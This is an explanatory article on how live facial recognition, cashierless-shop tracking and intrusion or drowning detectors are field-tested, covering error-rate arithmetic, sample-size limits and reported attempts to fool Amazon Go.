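# Adversarial and field testing of computer vision systems in public spaces

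## What is tested, and how to read the results

A computer vision system is software that analyzes camera images to determine things such as whose face is shown, whether someone has climbed a fence, or whether a swimmer has stopped moving. Police forces, shops, railways, schools and swimming pools run these systems on fixed cameras and at entrances. In a field test, the tester sends people past the cameras, or stages events in front of them, and counts how often the system is correct. In an adversarial test, someone deliberately tries to make the system make mistakes.

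Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the faces in a live camera feed with a watchlist of reference photographs and raises an alert on a possible match. Police use it to look for wanted people in busy streets. In a cashierless shop, cameras track each customer and record what they take from the shelves, so the shop can charge them without a till. Intrusion detection monitors a boundary, such as the edge of a railway line, and raises an alarm when a person crosses it. Drowning detection monitors a pool and alerts the lifeguard to a swimmer who sinks or lies still. Weapon detection refers either to software that looks for a visible gun in ordinary camera pictures or to walk-through scanners that sense objects under clothing or in bags.

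Live facial recognition (LFR) has the fullest public record of testing, so most examples below come from it. The same arithmetic applies to the other systems with small changes.

### One face, from camera to officer

Picture a woman walking down a shopping street towards a police LFR camera. What happens to her image, and what can go wrong with it, follows a fairly standard chain, which OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024) sets out in detail. (OSAC is an American body that drafts guidance for forensic science.)

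The camera has to capture enough pixels of a passer-by's face. This is usually measured between the centres of the eyes, where most software works best with 64 to 128 pixels. Adult eyes are about 64 mm apart, so a requirement of 80 pixels means 1.25 pixels per millimetre. At that resolution, a camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide can cover a strip only about 1.5 metres across. The zone of recognition is the space in which a face is large enough, sharp enough and well enough lit, and it is usually much smaller than the whole picture. A passer-by may cross it with low sun behind them, looking down, or behind somebody taller. Ordinary surveillance cameras are mounted too high for face recognition, and OSAC recommends a height of roughly 1.8 to 2.4 metres. Operators can also narrow the pavement to steer people through the zone, but past a certain point the crowd bunches up and people hide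 the faces of those behind them.

Next, a detector has to find her face in the video. Most cameras deliver 25 or 30 frames a second, and most LFR systems process between 5 and 20 of these, more for a hurrying crowd than for a queue. When a frame holds more faces than the processor can handle, the software may skip some footage to catch up. If she walks through during the skipped frames, the system will produce no alert and no log entry, so testers can't find such misses by checking the log.

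The software turns each face it finds into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, and compares this with the template of every photograph on the watchlist. Each pair gets a comparison score, which is higher when the faces are more alike. A poor or old watchlist photograph lowers the score even when the street image is perfect. Putting several photographs of the same person on the list reduces misses.

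The system raises an alert if a face-match score exceeds the threshold. If none does, OSAC advises deleting the person's image and template at once. Products use different scoring scales, so one police system may run at a threshold of 55 and another at 0.6, and the two numbers can't be compared. Some systems raise the alert on the first image that exceeds the threshold and record that score, although a later image of the same person might have scored higher. An analyst who has only those logs can't work out which alerts would still have occurred at a stricter threshold.

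In the last step, an operator compares the street image with the watchlist photograph and judges whether they show the same person. In *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing*, a report of a workshop with London's Metropolitan Police, Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald record two worries about this step: operators can bring their own biases, and it is unclear how confident they feel about overruling the machine. In its guidance *Key performance metrics* (2022), the College of Policing asks British police forces to measure the delay between a person passing the camera and the alert, because an officer still has to decide whether to stop that person before they have walked too far.

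A test result applies only to the parts of this chain that the test covered. For example, running stored pictures through the matching software doesn't test the effects of sunlight, skipped frames or the operator.

The other systems have similar chains. Gun-detection software scores each suspicious patch of the image and raises an alert if the score is above a cut-off. A drowning detector might raise an alert after someone has been still for a set number of seconds, which is also a threshold. The cashierless shop differs because it normally produces a bill for every customer, and an error may mean that the bill has a wrong item, leaves one out or includes somebody else's shopping.

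### The error rates and what they count

One passage of one person through the zone of recognition is a recognition opportunity. If the person is on the watchlist, the system either raises the correct alert or misses them. If the person isn't, the system either stays silent, as it should, or raises a false alert. Testers summarise the outcomes with two rates:

- True positive identification rate (TPIR) = correct alerts ÷ passages by people on the watchlist
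- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = false alerts ÷ passages by people not on the watchlist

These definitions come from a series of international standards for testing biometric systems, which recognise people by their bodies or behaviour. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021) also defines the miss rate, or false negative identification rate, as 1 − TPIR. A watchlisted person who triggers an alert for somebody else's photograph counts as a miss, because the system has to return the correct identity. The first printing gave TPIR as 1 − FPIR by mistake, and ISO/IEC issued a corrected version in September 2024. TPIR and FPIR describe different groups of people, so neither can be calculated from the other.

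Police documents often use other names for the same measures. The College of Policing uses the terms "true recognition rate" and "false alert rate".

The denominator of TPIR depends on how a recognition opportunity is defined. OSAC defines it as the period in which a person walks through the zone. The glossary in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a report by Britain's measurement institute, adds that the person is facing towards the camera. A wanted man who passes with his head turned is therefore a miss under OSAC's definition but is excluded under the laboratory's, which gives a higher TPIR for the same street.

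Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It is the measure that matters most to the officer who receives an alert and to the person the officer stops. It is also the least likely of the three to stay the same from one deployment to another, because it depends on how many wanted people walk by.

All of these measures need ground truth, an independent record of what really happened. For alerts, the tester can get some of it by checking people's identity. Misses are much harder to count, because when a wanted person walks past unrecognised, the system doesn't record the miss and the police don't know the person was there. The only practical way to measure them is to put photographs of known people on the watchlist and have those people walk past the cameras. These people are called seeded participants, and they are generally volunteers or police staff. The TPIR that a force publishes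 is therefore a rate for seeded participants, and it applies to wanted people only so far as the two groups look, walk and behave alike.

FPIR has a different problem because it requires a count of everyone who passed. OSAC lists the options, all of them imperfect. People can count by hand, which is accurate until they tire. They can count only during sample periods, if those include both busy and quiet times. Or they can use the system's own tally of detected faces, but that tally omits every face the detector missed and counts a person twice if they are briefly hidden behind someone. Undercounting makes the FPIR look higher than it is, and double counting makes it look lower.

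The count of false alerts is also somewhat uncertain. If the operator wrongly dismisses a correct alert, it is counted as false. If officers lose the person in the crowd, nobody will know whether the alert was correct, and OSAC advises recording it as unconfirmed. But OSAC's working formula for FPIR subtracts only confirmed identifications from the alerts, so it counts unconfirmed alerts as errors. A reader comparing two police forces should check how each counts unconfirmed alerts.

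### Moving the threshold

Suppose ten seeded participants each walk past once, and their highest scores are 41, 52, 57, 61, 63, 66, 70, 72, 78 and 83. Ten thousand other people also pass. Nearly all of them score low against every photograph on the list, but a few resemble someone on it, and the five highest scores among them are 49, 53, 56, 58 and 64. The operator can choose any threshold, and these scores then determine how many participants the system detects and how many other people it wrongly flags.

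| Threshold | Correct alerts (of 10) | TPIR | False alerts (of 10,000) | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 90% | 4 | 0.04% |
| 60 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 65 | 5 | 50% | 0 | none observed |

Because the two sets of scores overlap, every threshold produces some errors. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. Real systems behave in the same way, though good ones have much less overlap. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut the FPIR from 1.2% to 0.05% and the TPIR from 94% to 87%. A TPIR quoted without its FPIR is therefore of little use, because an operator can usually raise the TPIR just by lowering the threshold, and only the FPIR shows how much the false alerts increased.

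A larger watchlist also produces more false matches, because each extra photograph is another chance of an accidental resemblance. If the chance of a false match between one passer-by and one photograph is p, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match against N photographs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is very nearly N × p when that product is small. With p at 1 in 10 million, increasing the watchlist from 2,000 photographs to 20,000 raises the FPIR from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, while the TPIR hardly changes.

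The National Physical Laboratory relies on this proportionality when it tests with a very large watchlist and scales the FPIR down to lists of ordinary size, so the small figures in its summary are projections. The College of Policing tells forces that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass the camera and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist. Under the approximation above, doubling either one doubles the false alerts. The College's ranking may still hold in practice if crowds vary more from day to day than watchlists do, but a force that makes its list ten times longer can expect about ten times as many false alerts.

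### Rare targets and false alerts

In a large-crowd example, 50,000 people walk past the camera in one day, and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The TPIR is 80% and the FPIR is 1 in 5,000.

Of the 10 people on the list, the system catches 10 × 0.8 = 8. Of the other 49,990, it wrongly flags 49,990 ÷ 5,000, or about 10. The operator receives about 18 alerts, 8 of them correct, and precision is 8 ÷ 18, or about 44%. More than half the alerts point at the wrong person, although the system passes over 4,999 out of every 5,000 innocent people correctly. (These are averages. With an expected 10 false alerts, the real number on a given day would usually fall somewhere between 4 and 17.)

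In general, if a share b of the people passing are on the watchlist,

precision = b × TPIR ÷ [b × TPIR + (1 − b) × FPIR]

and b, the base rate, does much of the work. With 100 wanted people in the same crowd, the system would raise 80 correct alerts and still about 10 false ones, for a precision of 89%. With a single wanted person, precision drops to about 7%. The software is the same in all three cases. This is why a high precision at one location is weak evidence about the software: the police may simply have chosen a street where many of the people on their list go shopping.

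Improving the TPIR doesn't help precision much here. A system that identified all 10 wanted people would have 10 correct alerts out of 20, a precision of 50%. Cutting the FPIR tenfold, to 1 in 50,000, would give 8 correct alerts and 1 false one, a precision of 89%. The College of Policing suggests that forces keep the FPIR at 1 in 1,000 or lower in most circumstances. A system at that limit would produce about 50 false alerts from this crowd and have a precision of about 14%.

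The example also shows why OSAC calls a single "accuracy" figure an incorrect way to describe these systems. On this hypothetical day, the system makes 12 mistakes in 50,000 passages (2 misses and 10 false alerts), so its accuracy is 99.976%. A system that was switched off would make 10 mistakes, all of them misses, and score 99.98%.

The same arithmetic applies to the other systems, perhaps more strongly. Very few people who walk into a school on a given morning have a gun, and very few swimmers drown, so b is close to zero and even a low false alarm rate per person or per hour can overwhelm staff with false alarms. The consequences of a false alarm depend on the place, since a lifeguard can glance at a swimmer in two seconds, while a gun alarm may bring armed police.

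### Stored video, staged trials and live use

Testers have long sorted biometric tests into three types. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) credits the scheme to earlier work by Phillips and colleagues, and the ISO/IEC standards still use it.

| | Technology evaluation | Scenario evaluation | Operational evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
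| What runs | Software, on stored images or video | A complete system, in a simulated use | A complete system, in its real place of use |
| Who appears | Whoever is in the recordings | Recruited people under instruction | The real public, sometimes with a test crew |
| Ground truth | Known links between images and people | The tester's own record of who did what | Largely unknown without extra observation |
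| Repeatable? | Yes | Roughly, if conditions stay controlled | No |

A technology evaluation is easy to repeat and can be very large. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 2* (2007) points out that the tester can compare every person in the collection with every other one, so 1,000 people yield hundreds of thousands of pairs of different faces. Testers can also run competing products on exactly the same pictures. However, the results depend on which pictures are used. Mansfield and Wayman ask for a collection that is neither too hard nor too easy for the products under test. If someone has already removed the blurred images, the software will do better than it would on the street, so ISO/IEC requires testers to report the share they discarded. Part 2 calls a collection "tainted" if a supplier has already had access to it or used it for tuning.

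In a scenario evaluation, real people walk up to a real camera, so the test includes poor capture, delay and awkward behaviour. Most staged break-ins and simulated drownings are tests of this kind. The tester knows what happened because they arranged it, but the results also depend on their choices about how people walk, what they wear and how the fake emergency looks.

An operational evaluation is more realistic than a controlled test, but its results are harder to interpret. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 6* (2012) states that ground truth will generally be unknown, so the basic figures from a live system show only how often it accepted or rejected people. Turning these into error rates takes additional observation. One way to get it is to seed the crowd with participants whose identities are known, but the same document cautions that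 a test crew with special instructions will produce different results from ordinary users. Performance also changes with the weather, the crowd and the staff, so good results from a week in June may not predict performance in December.

Tests don't always fit one category. The National Physical Laboratory correctly labels its 2026 work a technology evaluation, since it ran software on stored video. But the video came from real police deployments in busy streets, with seeded participants walking among the public. This makes the test far more realistic than one on passport photographs, though it still leaves out the operators. A test's label is less informative than where the images came from, who knew they were taking part, and which stages of the process were running.

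### Difficult conditions and deliberate deception

None of the measures described so far cover people who are trying to defeat the system. Part 1 of the standard excludes such people from its scope, and Part 6 excludes vulnerability testing.

Ordinary difficulty is anything that makes recognition harder without anyone intending it, such as sunlight, rain on the lens, a sun hat, a dense crowd, or a walker looking down at a phone. It affects some people more than others. Sadek and colleagues report that the Metropolitan Police's system was less likely to recognise shorter people, especially when the street was very busy. Because this kind of difficulty varies more or less by chance from one passage to the next, a rate is a sensible way to summarise it. A TPIR of 80% in July sunshine is a reasonable forecast for similar people on similar days.

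People may also try to deceive these systems in several ways. A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a biometric system by showing its camera something such as a photograph or a mask. An adversarial pattern is a printed image or texture computed to make a vision model make mistakes. Low-tech methods include hiding one item behind another in a shop or wearing a hood. The person may be trying to go unrecognised, which results in a miss if it works, or to pass for somebody else, which results in a false match.

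People trying to deceive a computer vision system choose the worst conditions for it, can practise, and can tell others what worked. If a camera accidentally misses an average of one wanted person in five among ordinary walkers, we can't tell from that figure whether a cheap trick would defeat it nine times in ten. Tests of deception therefore measure which methods work, how reliably, what they cost, and how much knowledge of the system they require. A failed attack is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because the next attacker may try something else.

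A test is adversarial if the subject is trying to fool the system. A camera can't detect that intention, since a cap worn against the sun looks the same as one worn to hide from the police. Testers can still specify it in their instructions. An actor who follows a script to climb a fence is only imitating an intruder, while one told to get over the fence without setting off the alarm is trying to fool the system. A report that describes both only as "simulated intrusions" leaves out this difference, which is the most important thing about them.

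### How much a test of a given size can show

*The confidence interval.* Suppose that the system recognises seeded participants on 80 of 100 independent walks. The observed TPIR is 80%, but another hundred walks would probably give a slightly different number. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n independent trials is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

For 80 successes in 100 walks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, and the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Halving the width takes four times as many walks, so 320 successes in 400 would give an interval of 76% to 84%.

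Small tests therefore can't show which of two products is better when their performance is fairly close. If one system scores 80 out of 100 and a rival scores 86, the difference is 6 percentage points with a margin of about 10 either way, so the rival may well be the worse of the two. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If all the walks took place on sunny days, it doesn't cover performance in rain, however many walks there were.

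The formula breaks down when the observed rate is at or near 0% or 100%. Ten successes in ten walks would give an interval of zero width, as if ten walks had proved the system perfect. (Other formulas, such as Wilson's, behave better at the edges.)

*The rule of three.* When a test of n independent trials shows no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that p is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large. Doctors have the same problem with drugs that have harmed nobody so far. A reading list from NIST (2015), the American standards institute, includes a 1983 paper on the problem by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes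 Wrong, Is Everything Allright?"

So a weapon detector that finds the test gun on all 30 independent passes may still miss it on up to about 10% of passes. In the threshold table above, the setting of 65 produced no false alerts in 10,000 passages, but its true FPIR could be as high as 3 in 10,000, so the setting of 60, which produced one false alert, may be no worse.

By the same rule, a tester needs about 3,000 passages without a single false alert to support a claim that the FPIR is below 1 in 1,000, and about 15,000 for 1 in 5,000. This is why OSAC calls it almost impracticable to measure FPIR with volunteers alone. The test has to include the passing public, which makes it difficult to count passages and establish ground truth.

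*The design effect.* Both rules assume independent trials. The contents page of BSI (2006), the British edition of the older Part 1, lists the rule of three under a heading that includes this condition. Field tests nearly always violate it, because volunteers are scarce and each one walks past many times. One person's walks resemble each other because the face, height and watchlist photograph are the same each time. Someone the system missed on the first walk is therefore more likely than average to be missed on the second.

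Statisticians write the degree of resemblance as ρ (rho), the correlation between trials in the same group. It is 0 if one walk by a person gives no information about that person's next, and 1 if all of a person's walks come out the same. When each person makes m walks, the variance of the estimated rate grows by the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the test is worth only as much as one with n ÷ D independent walks.

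If 20 volunteers each walk past the system 10 times, and the correlation between walks by the same person (ρ) is 0.25, the design effect is D = 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. The 200 walks then carry about as much information as 62 independent walks. If the system recognised people on 80% of the walks, the interval would be about 70% to 90% after allowing for this correlation, compared with about 74% to 86% if all the walks were treated as independent. If there were no misses, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate, compared with 1.5% for 200 independent walks.

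More walks by the same people soon add little information. As m grows, the number of independent people that one volunteer's walks count for approaches 1 ÷ ρ, which is 4 in this example, so even a thousand walks by one volunteer would count for fewer than four people. Recruiting more volunteers is nearly always better than having the same ones repeat the walk.

Test reports rarely publish ρ, but sometimes a reader can work it out. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 401 participants made about 4,000 walks. The report gives the TPIR a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, where independent walks would have given about 0.5. That implies a design effect somewhat above 3 and a ρ of roughly a quarter, part of which presumably reflects the day on which each person walked. The laboratory's analysts sensibly calculated a rate for each participant and then averaged those rates. If a report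 gives only the total number of walks, the reader also needs the number of walkers.

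## Employees trying to fool a cashierless shop

Amazon tested its first cashierless shop, Amazon Go, on its own employees for more than a year before opening it to the public. The shop was a small convenience store below the company's offices in Seattle. Employees could shop there from 2016, according to Morris's *Amazon's Cashier-Free Store Opens to the Public Tomorrow in Seattle* (2018). Retail Customer Experience's *Amazon Go store now open to the public* (2018) reports that the trial lasted 14 months, until the public opening on 22 January 2018.

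Amazon calls the technology Just Walk Out. Shoppers scan a code from a phone app at the gate, and the app charges their Amazon account after they leave. Gérard Medioni, who led the research team, told Amazon's news site that "determining who took what" is harder than people think.

Amazon had planned to open the shop in early 2017 but postponed it because of faults found in the trial. *Amazon Go Almost Ready for Prime Time* (2017), from the American convenience store association NACS, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from that March describing the problems. The system had trouble tracking more than about 20 people at once, and it lost track of items that someone had moved from their usual place on the shelf. According to the report, it worked flawlessly when there were only a few customers inside or when they moved slowly.

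By November 2017 the system had improved markedly, according to *Amazon's cashierless store is almost ready for prime time*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in the Daily Herald. It worked well for people shopping alone but still had trouble charging groups accurately, especially families with children who grabbed things. Engineers were adjusting the sensors to detect when a child ate something while wandering around. They were also working out whom to charge when a couple shopped together, and Amazon encouraged employees to buy lunch there in pairs.

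If one member of a couple takes a sandwich off the shelf and hands it to the other, the system needs a rule about who pays, even if it has tracked everything correctly. When the shop opened, Digital Trends reported that the app's instructions warned customers against handing items to other shoppers, because the person who took the item would apparently be charged. A tester has to know this rule to judge whether a bill is wrong.

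### Three employees in Pikachu costumes

According to the same Bloomberg story, three employees in the trial put on bright yellow costumes of Pikachu, a Pokémon character, and walked around the shop taking sandwiches, drinks and snacks. The system identified all three and charged the right accounts.

The account comes from one unnamed person "familiar with the situation", and Amazon declined to comment. Other outlets repeated it, but they all relied on Bloomberg, so their articles are not independent evidence. Some also made it sound more impressive. Reisinger (2017), in *Not Even Pokemon Costumes Can Fool Amazon's Cashier-Free Store*, wrote that the shops could catch thieves hiding in such a costume, although nobody in the story was hiding their identity from the shop or trying to avoid payment.

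Gizmodo pointed out at the time that the story was misleading because customers scan their phones on the way in. If the three employees entered in the usual way, the scans identified the accounts to charge before any camera had to recognise anyone. A costume that covers the face is a serious obstacle for live facial recognition, which relies on the face alone, but this shop's system may not have needed to see faces.

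The costume didn't hide the purchases either. Bloomberg's source said that cameras and shelf sensors worked together, and *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a later article on the technology, says that the sensors detect weight. Removing a sandwich makes the shelf lighter by the same amount whatever the shopper is wearing.

The test may still have been difficult because three people in identical costumes look much the same from above, and software that tells customers apart by their clothes could confuse them when they pass each other. But it isn't clear from the story whether the three came close together or bought different things. If they all took the same items, the system could have mixed them up completely and still billed each of them correctly.

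A better test would isolate one part of the system at a time. To test tracking, employees in costume would each take a different set of items, cross paths repeatedly and stand close together, then repeat the same routes in ordinary clothes. The difference between the two error rates would show the effect of the costumes. The testers would switch off the shelf sensors for some runs to see how much the cameras can do alone. To test whether the system can recognise people by sight, they would let employees in without a scan and have the software identify them from stored pictures, which the shop didn't need it to do.

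Three successes are also little evidence. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact calculation behind it still applies. If the system charges costumed shoppers correctly with probability p, the chance of three successes in a row is p³, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.37. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 37%.

Even a lower limit of 37% is too high, because the three employees wore the same costume in the same shop on the same day. If their results were certain to match, the test would count as one trial, and the lower limit would drop to 5%. Showing that the success rate is at least 99% would take about 300 independent trials without an error.

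### Trying to leave without paying

After the opening, journalists and curious customers ran their own tests, and most early attempts to cheat failed. Ladders, a careers website, collected several from the first days. The system charged a journalist who hid an item in a bag under his arm and a shopper who snatched a soda off the shelf as fast as he could. In a more ordinary test, Sanders, a reporter for the Seattle newspaper *The Stranger*, picked up cookies and mints, put the mints back, and paid only for the cookies.

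The first publicised failure was an accident. Deirdre Bosa, a CNBC reporter, left on opening day with a yogurt that never appeared on her bill. According to SupplyChainBrain, Gianna Puerini, the Amazon vice president in charge of the shop, replied that such errors were so rare that "we didn't even bother building in a feature" for customers to report them, and that she had not had one herself in a year.

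Puerini's year without an error is better evidence than the costumes, but it doesn't rule out a fair number of errors. If she shopped there every working day, she made about 250 visits, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the share of visits with an error. If she went once a week, the limit is about 6%. Her visits were probably similar to one another, which raises both limits. I think the missing report button matters more than her record, because a customer who gets a free yogurt has little reason to complain and in 2018 had no easy way to do so.

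Some deliberate tricks did work. In the undated coldattic.info post *I tricked the Amazon Go store*, a visitor describes having an accomplice swap two items on the shelf. The visitor took one, and the system charged for the other. This looks like the fault with moved items that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported before the opening. Amazon may not have fully fixed it, or the trick may have exposed a similar one.

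A reporter found another weakness in February 2020, when Amazon opened a larger shop in Seattle called Go Grocery. According to Business Insider, Sam Machkovech of the technology site *Ars Technica* first tried juggling fruit and vegetables in front of the cameras, which didn't fool the system. He then went into the bathroom, put on a jacket and came out again, and the shop failed to charge him for several items. It did charge him for an avocado that he had left outside the bathroom.

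The three employees in Pikachu costumes apparently looked the same from the time they entered until they left, so the system could track them without identifying the people inside. Machkovech changed his jacket in the bathroom, out of sight, halfway through his visit. The system most likely failed to link the man who came out with the man who had gone in, although one attempt can't rule out other causes. A change of jacket is a much weaker disguise than a Pikachu costume, but it came at a point where the system had to recognise him again.

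Amazon replied that it spent most of its time on the "99.9% of well-intentioned shoppers" and not on deterring a few bad actors. That percentage describes the customers and doesn't measure how often the bills are right. The priority is reasonable for a business, since a shop can afford to lose some vegetables. Amazon did not claim in its reply that the system could resist determined cheats.

Reporters found similar errors at Standard Cognition, a rival company that used cameras without shelf sensors. In MIT Technology Review's *I Tried Shoplifting in a Store without Cashiers and Here's What Happened*, a reporter visited the company's demonstration shop and pushed a can of Red Bull up her shirt. The system detected the can but missed one of her two bottles of Coke and added a bottle of soap she didn't have. NACS's *Cashier-less Store Still a Work in Progress* (2018) describes a *New York Times*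 reporter's visit to the company's shop in San Francisco. She picked up a second bag of popcorn, put it back, then grabbed it again on the way out, and the system didn't charge her for it. It charged another customer for macaroni he had only handled, and an assistant gave him a refund.

In these stories, handling an item in a confusing way often worked better than hiding it. Standard Cognition told *MIT Technology Review* that it classified items correctly 98% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, the system would get every item right in 94% of 3-item baskets, 82% of 10-item baskets and 55% of 30-item baskets.

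### How many purchases people reviewed

The visitor who swapped the two items waited 15 to 20 minutes for a receipt, while the accomplice waited about 5 minutes and a companion who spent little time in the shop waited 2 or 3. The blog post suggests that the system may have sent the difficult cases to human reviewers.

The role of those reviewers later caused a public dispute. In May 2023 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people working on Just Walk Out as of mid-2022, including reviewers in India. The Information also reported that reviewers checked up to 700 of every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 50, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*. The figures attracted little attention until April 2024, when they spread widely online, often as a claim that people in India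 were simply watching shoppers and acting as remote cashiers. The Information complained that these retellings had distorted its story.

Wooden (2024) reports in *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* that Amazon called these accounts erroneous. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports* quotes the company as saying that most AI systems improve through people labelling real and artificial data. Amazon did accept that staff might also check "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software couldn't identify purchases with full confidence.

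The reported figure of 700 in 1,000 and Amazon's claim of a small minority could both be true if the technology had improved a great deal between mid-2022, the date of the figure, and 2024, when Amazon replied. They may also count different things, since a worker who labels a video to train the software isn't necessarily correcting a customer's bill. Outsiders can't settle the matter unless Amazon gives a number.

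Even an agreed figure for the share of visits sent to review wouldn't be an error rate, because a reviewer may find that the software was right. The share also depends on how confident Amazon requires the software to be. This requirement works like the threshold in facial recognition, and lowering it sends fewer visits to reviewers but lets more mistakes through.

The dispute affects how we read the earlier tests, because a correct bill shows only that the whole system worked, and that system may include a person looking at the video. The costume story doesn't mention reviewers, so we can't tell whether software alone got those three bills right. A company that wants to know how good its software is should save the software's answer before any reviewer changes it, and score it separately from the final bill.

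In April 2024 Amazon was also removing Just Walk Out from most of the 47 larger Amazon Fresh grocery shops that had it, and replacing it with carts on which customers scan their own shopping. Amazon said it still believed in the technology for shops with a limited selection, where people buy only a few things. This distinction fits the basket calculation above, although costs and customers' habits may have influenced the decision as much.

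Amazon announced in January 2026 that it would close its remaining 15 Go and 57 Fresh shops (Fortune, 2026). The last day for most of them was 1 February, but those in California would stay open longer, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon's store closures may signal for unattended retail*. Amazon said it hadn't created a distinctive experience with "the right economic model" for large-scale expansion, so the closures aren't evidence that the cameras failed.

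The shops have closed, but Amazon still licenses the technology to other businesses, including stadiums, hospitals and universities. Amazon's *Autonomous checkout in action* reports more than 375 shops in five countries. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported another installation in late September. For goods such as concert merchandise, Amazon also offers walk-through lanes that read radio tags on the items, so the system doesn't have to work out from video what a customer is carrying.

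### What employees' attempts can show

Employees are good at finding faults with little extra effort, because they are already in the building, they need lunch, and the company can ask them what they took. If a fault affects 1 visit in 50, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 150 independent visits will run into it, and a busy office could make that many visits in a day or two. A single well-documented failure is also enough to prove that a fault exists, such as the system losing track of a customer who changes his jacket, provided that the record of what he took is reliable.

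To measure an error rate, the attempts have to represent some larger group. Employees choose their own tricks, so if 3 out of 10 succeed, the 30% depends mostly on which 10 they thought of. They may also know where the sensors are, which would make them better than ordinary customers at some kinds of cheating. But they are easier to track in other ways, because staff buying lunch at work seldom bring small children, and Amazon had trouble with families.

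Engineers also fix faults during the trial as employees report them, so adding up a year of results would mix the errors of many versions. The error rate that matters for the opening is that of the last version, which has to be measured with new visits after the fixes.

Selective publication makes it harder for outsiders to judge the system. Korosec (2017), in *Amazon Prepares to Launch Its Physical Store With No Cashiers*, writes that employees spent a year testing the shop and trying to trick it, but the Bloomberg story describes only the costumes. If employees had tried 20 tricks and half of them had worked, a source who wanted to show progress could still have told the story about Pikachu. Journalists have the opposite incentive, since a stolen yogurt is more newsworthy than a correct receipt. Combining the two sets of stories wouldn't cancel out these biases, because nobody knows how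 many attempts went unreported on either side.

A shop could measure its error rate fairly easily by having staff stop a random sample of customers at the exit, with their consent, and compare the contents of their bags with the bills that arrive later. This would catch both undercharging and overcharging, and the sample would include families, crowds and shoppers who change their minds about an item. To test the system against deliberate cheating, the company would have to list the tricks in advance, have several people try each one a fixed number of times, and publish every result.

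## Acted intrusions, drownings and other emergencies

Testers use actors, ask lifeguards to play casualties, or sink a dummy because real emergencies are rare. A busy shop has real purchases to test on all day, but a swimming pool may go for years without a drowning, and a power station has no intruders on most nights. Suppose a pool has one serious submersion every five years on average. The chance of seeing none during a one-year trial is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Measuring a detection rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points either way requires about 60 independent events, or about 300 years of testing at this pool.

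Staging also lets testers choose the conditions. Howell (2005), in *CCTV image library established*, reported that testing a surveillance system in enough places and kinds of weather could take up to a year, by which time newer technology had often overtaken the product.

Seeded participants in face recognition tests only have to walk past a camera, and people testing a weapon detector can carry a test gun through it. Tests of intrusion or drowning detection need someone to act out the event from a script.

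### From one event to a test matrix

A script starts with a definition of the event, which determines what counts as a correct alarm. The tester then chooses how and where the actor performs it, in what light, with how many people around, and with which distractors. A distractor is something harmless that might set off the alarm, such as a dog or a moving shadow. Without distractors, software that raises an alarm at any movement could get a perfect score.

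A tester might stage an intrusion in which a person enters the strip between a railway fence and the track. Choosing three ways of moving, three distances from the camera, three light levels and three things that may also be in view gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. At ten minutes each, the runs would take more than 13 hours, not counting time spent waiting for the right light.

Many faults show up when just two conditions coincide, for example when someone crawls in the dark. A tester can cover every such pair in nine runs:

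| Run | Movement | Distance | Light | Also in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk | Near | Day | Nothing |
| 2 | Walk | Middle | Dusk | People outside the fence |
| 3 | Walk | Far | Night | A dog |
| 4 | Crouch | Near | Dusk | A dog |
| 5 | Crouch | Middle | Night | Nothing |
| 6 | Crouch | Far | Day | People outside the fence |
| 7 | Crawl | Near | Night | People outside the fence |
| 8 | Crawl | Middle | Day | A dog |
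| 9 | Crawl | Far | Dusk | Nothing |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their settings. There are six ways to choose two columns, which makes 54 pairs. Each run covers six of them, so nine runs are exactly enough. The reduction in runs grows with the size of the problem. A fifth column with three settings would raise the full set to 243 combinations, but 11 runs would still cover every pair.

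The table doesn't include anyone crawling far from the camera at night, which is probably the hardest case and the one a real intruder would prefer. Nine runs cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings, so a sensible tester adds the worst cases by hand. Nine runs are also too few to measure a detection rate. If the system misses the intruder in run 7, the cause might be the crawling, the dark, the people outside or some mixture, and the tester has to repeat the run, changing one thing at a time. Measuring false alarms requires separate runs with the dog and no intruder.

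### Filming the intruders once

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, filmed scripts of this kind for i-LIDS, a video library that let it test every surveillance software product on the same acted events. The Home Office's user guide, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), covers abandoned bags in an underground station, illegally parked vehicles, people using a doorway, and a "sterile zone" between two security fences where nobody should be. The library also includes thermal and infrared footage of attackers on foot, swimming and in boats, and a set of films that follows one person across five cameras.

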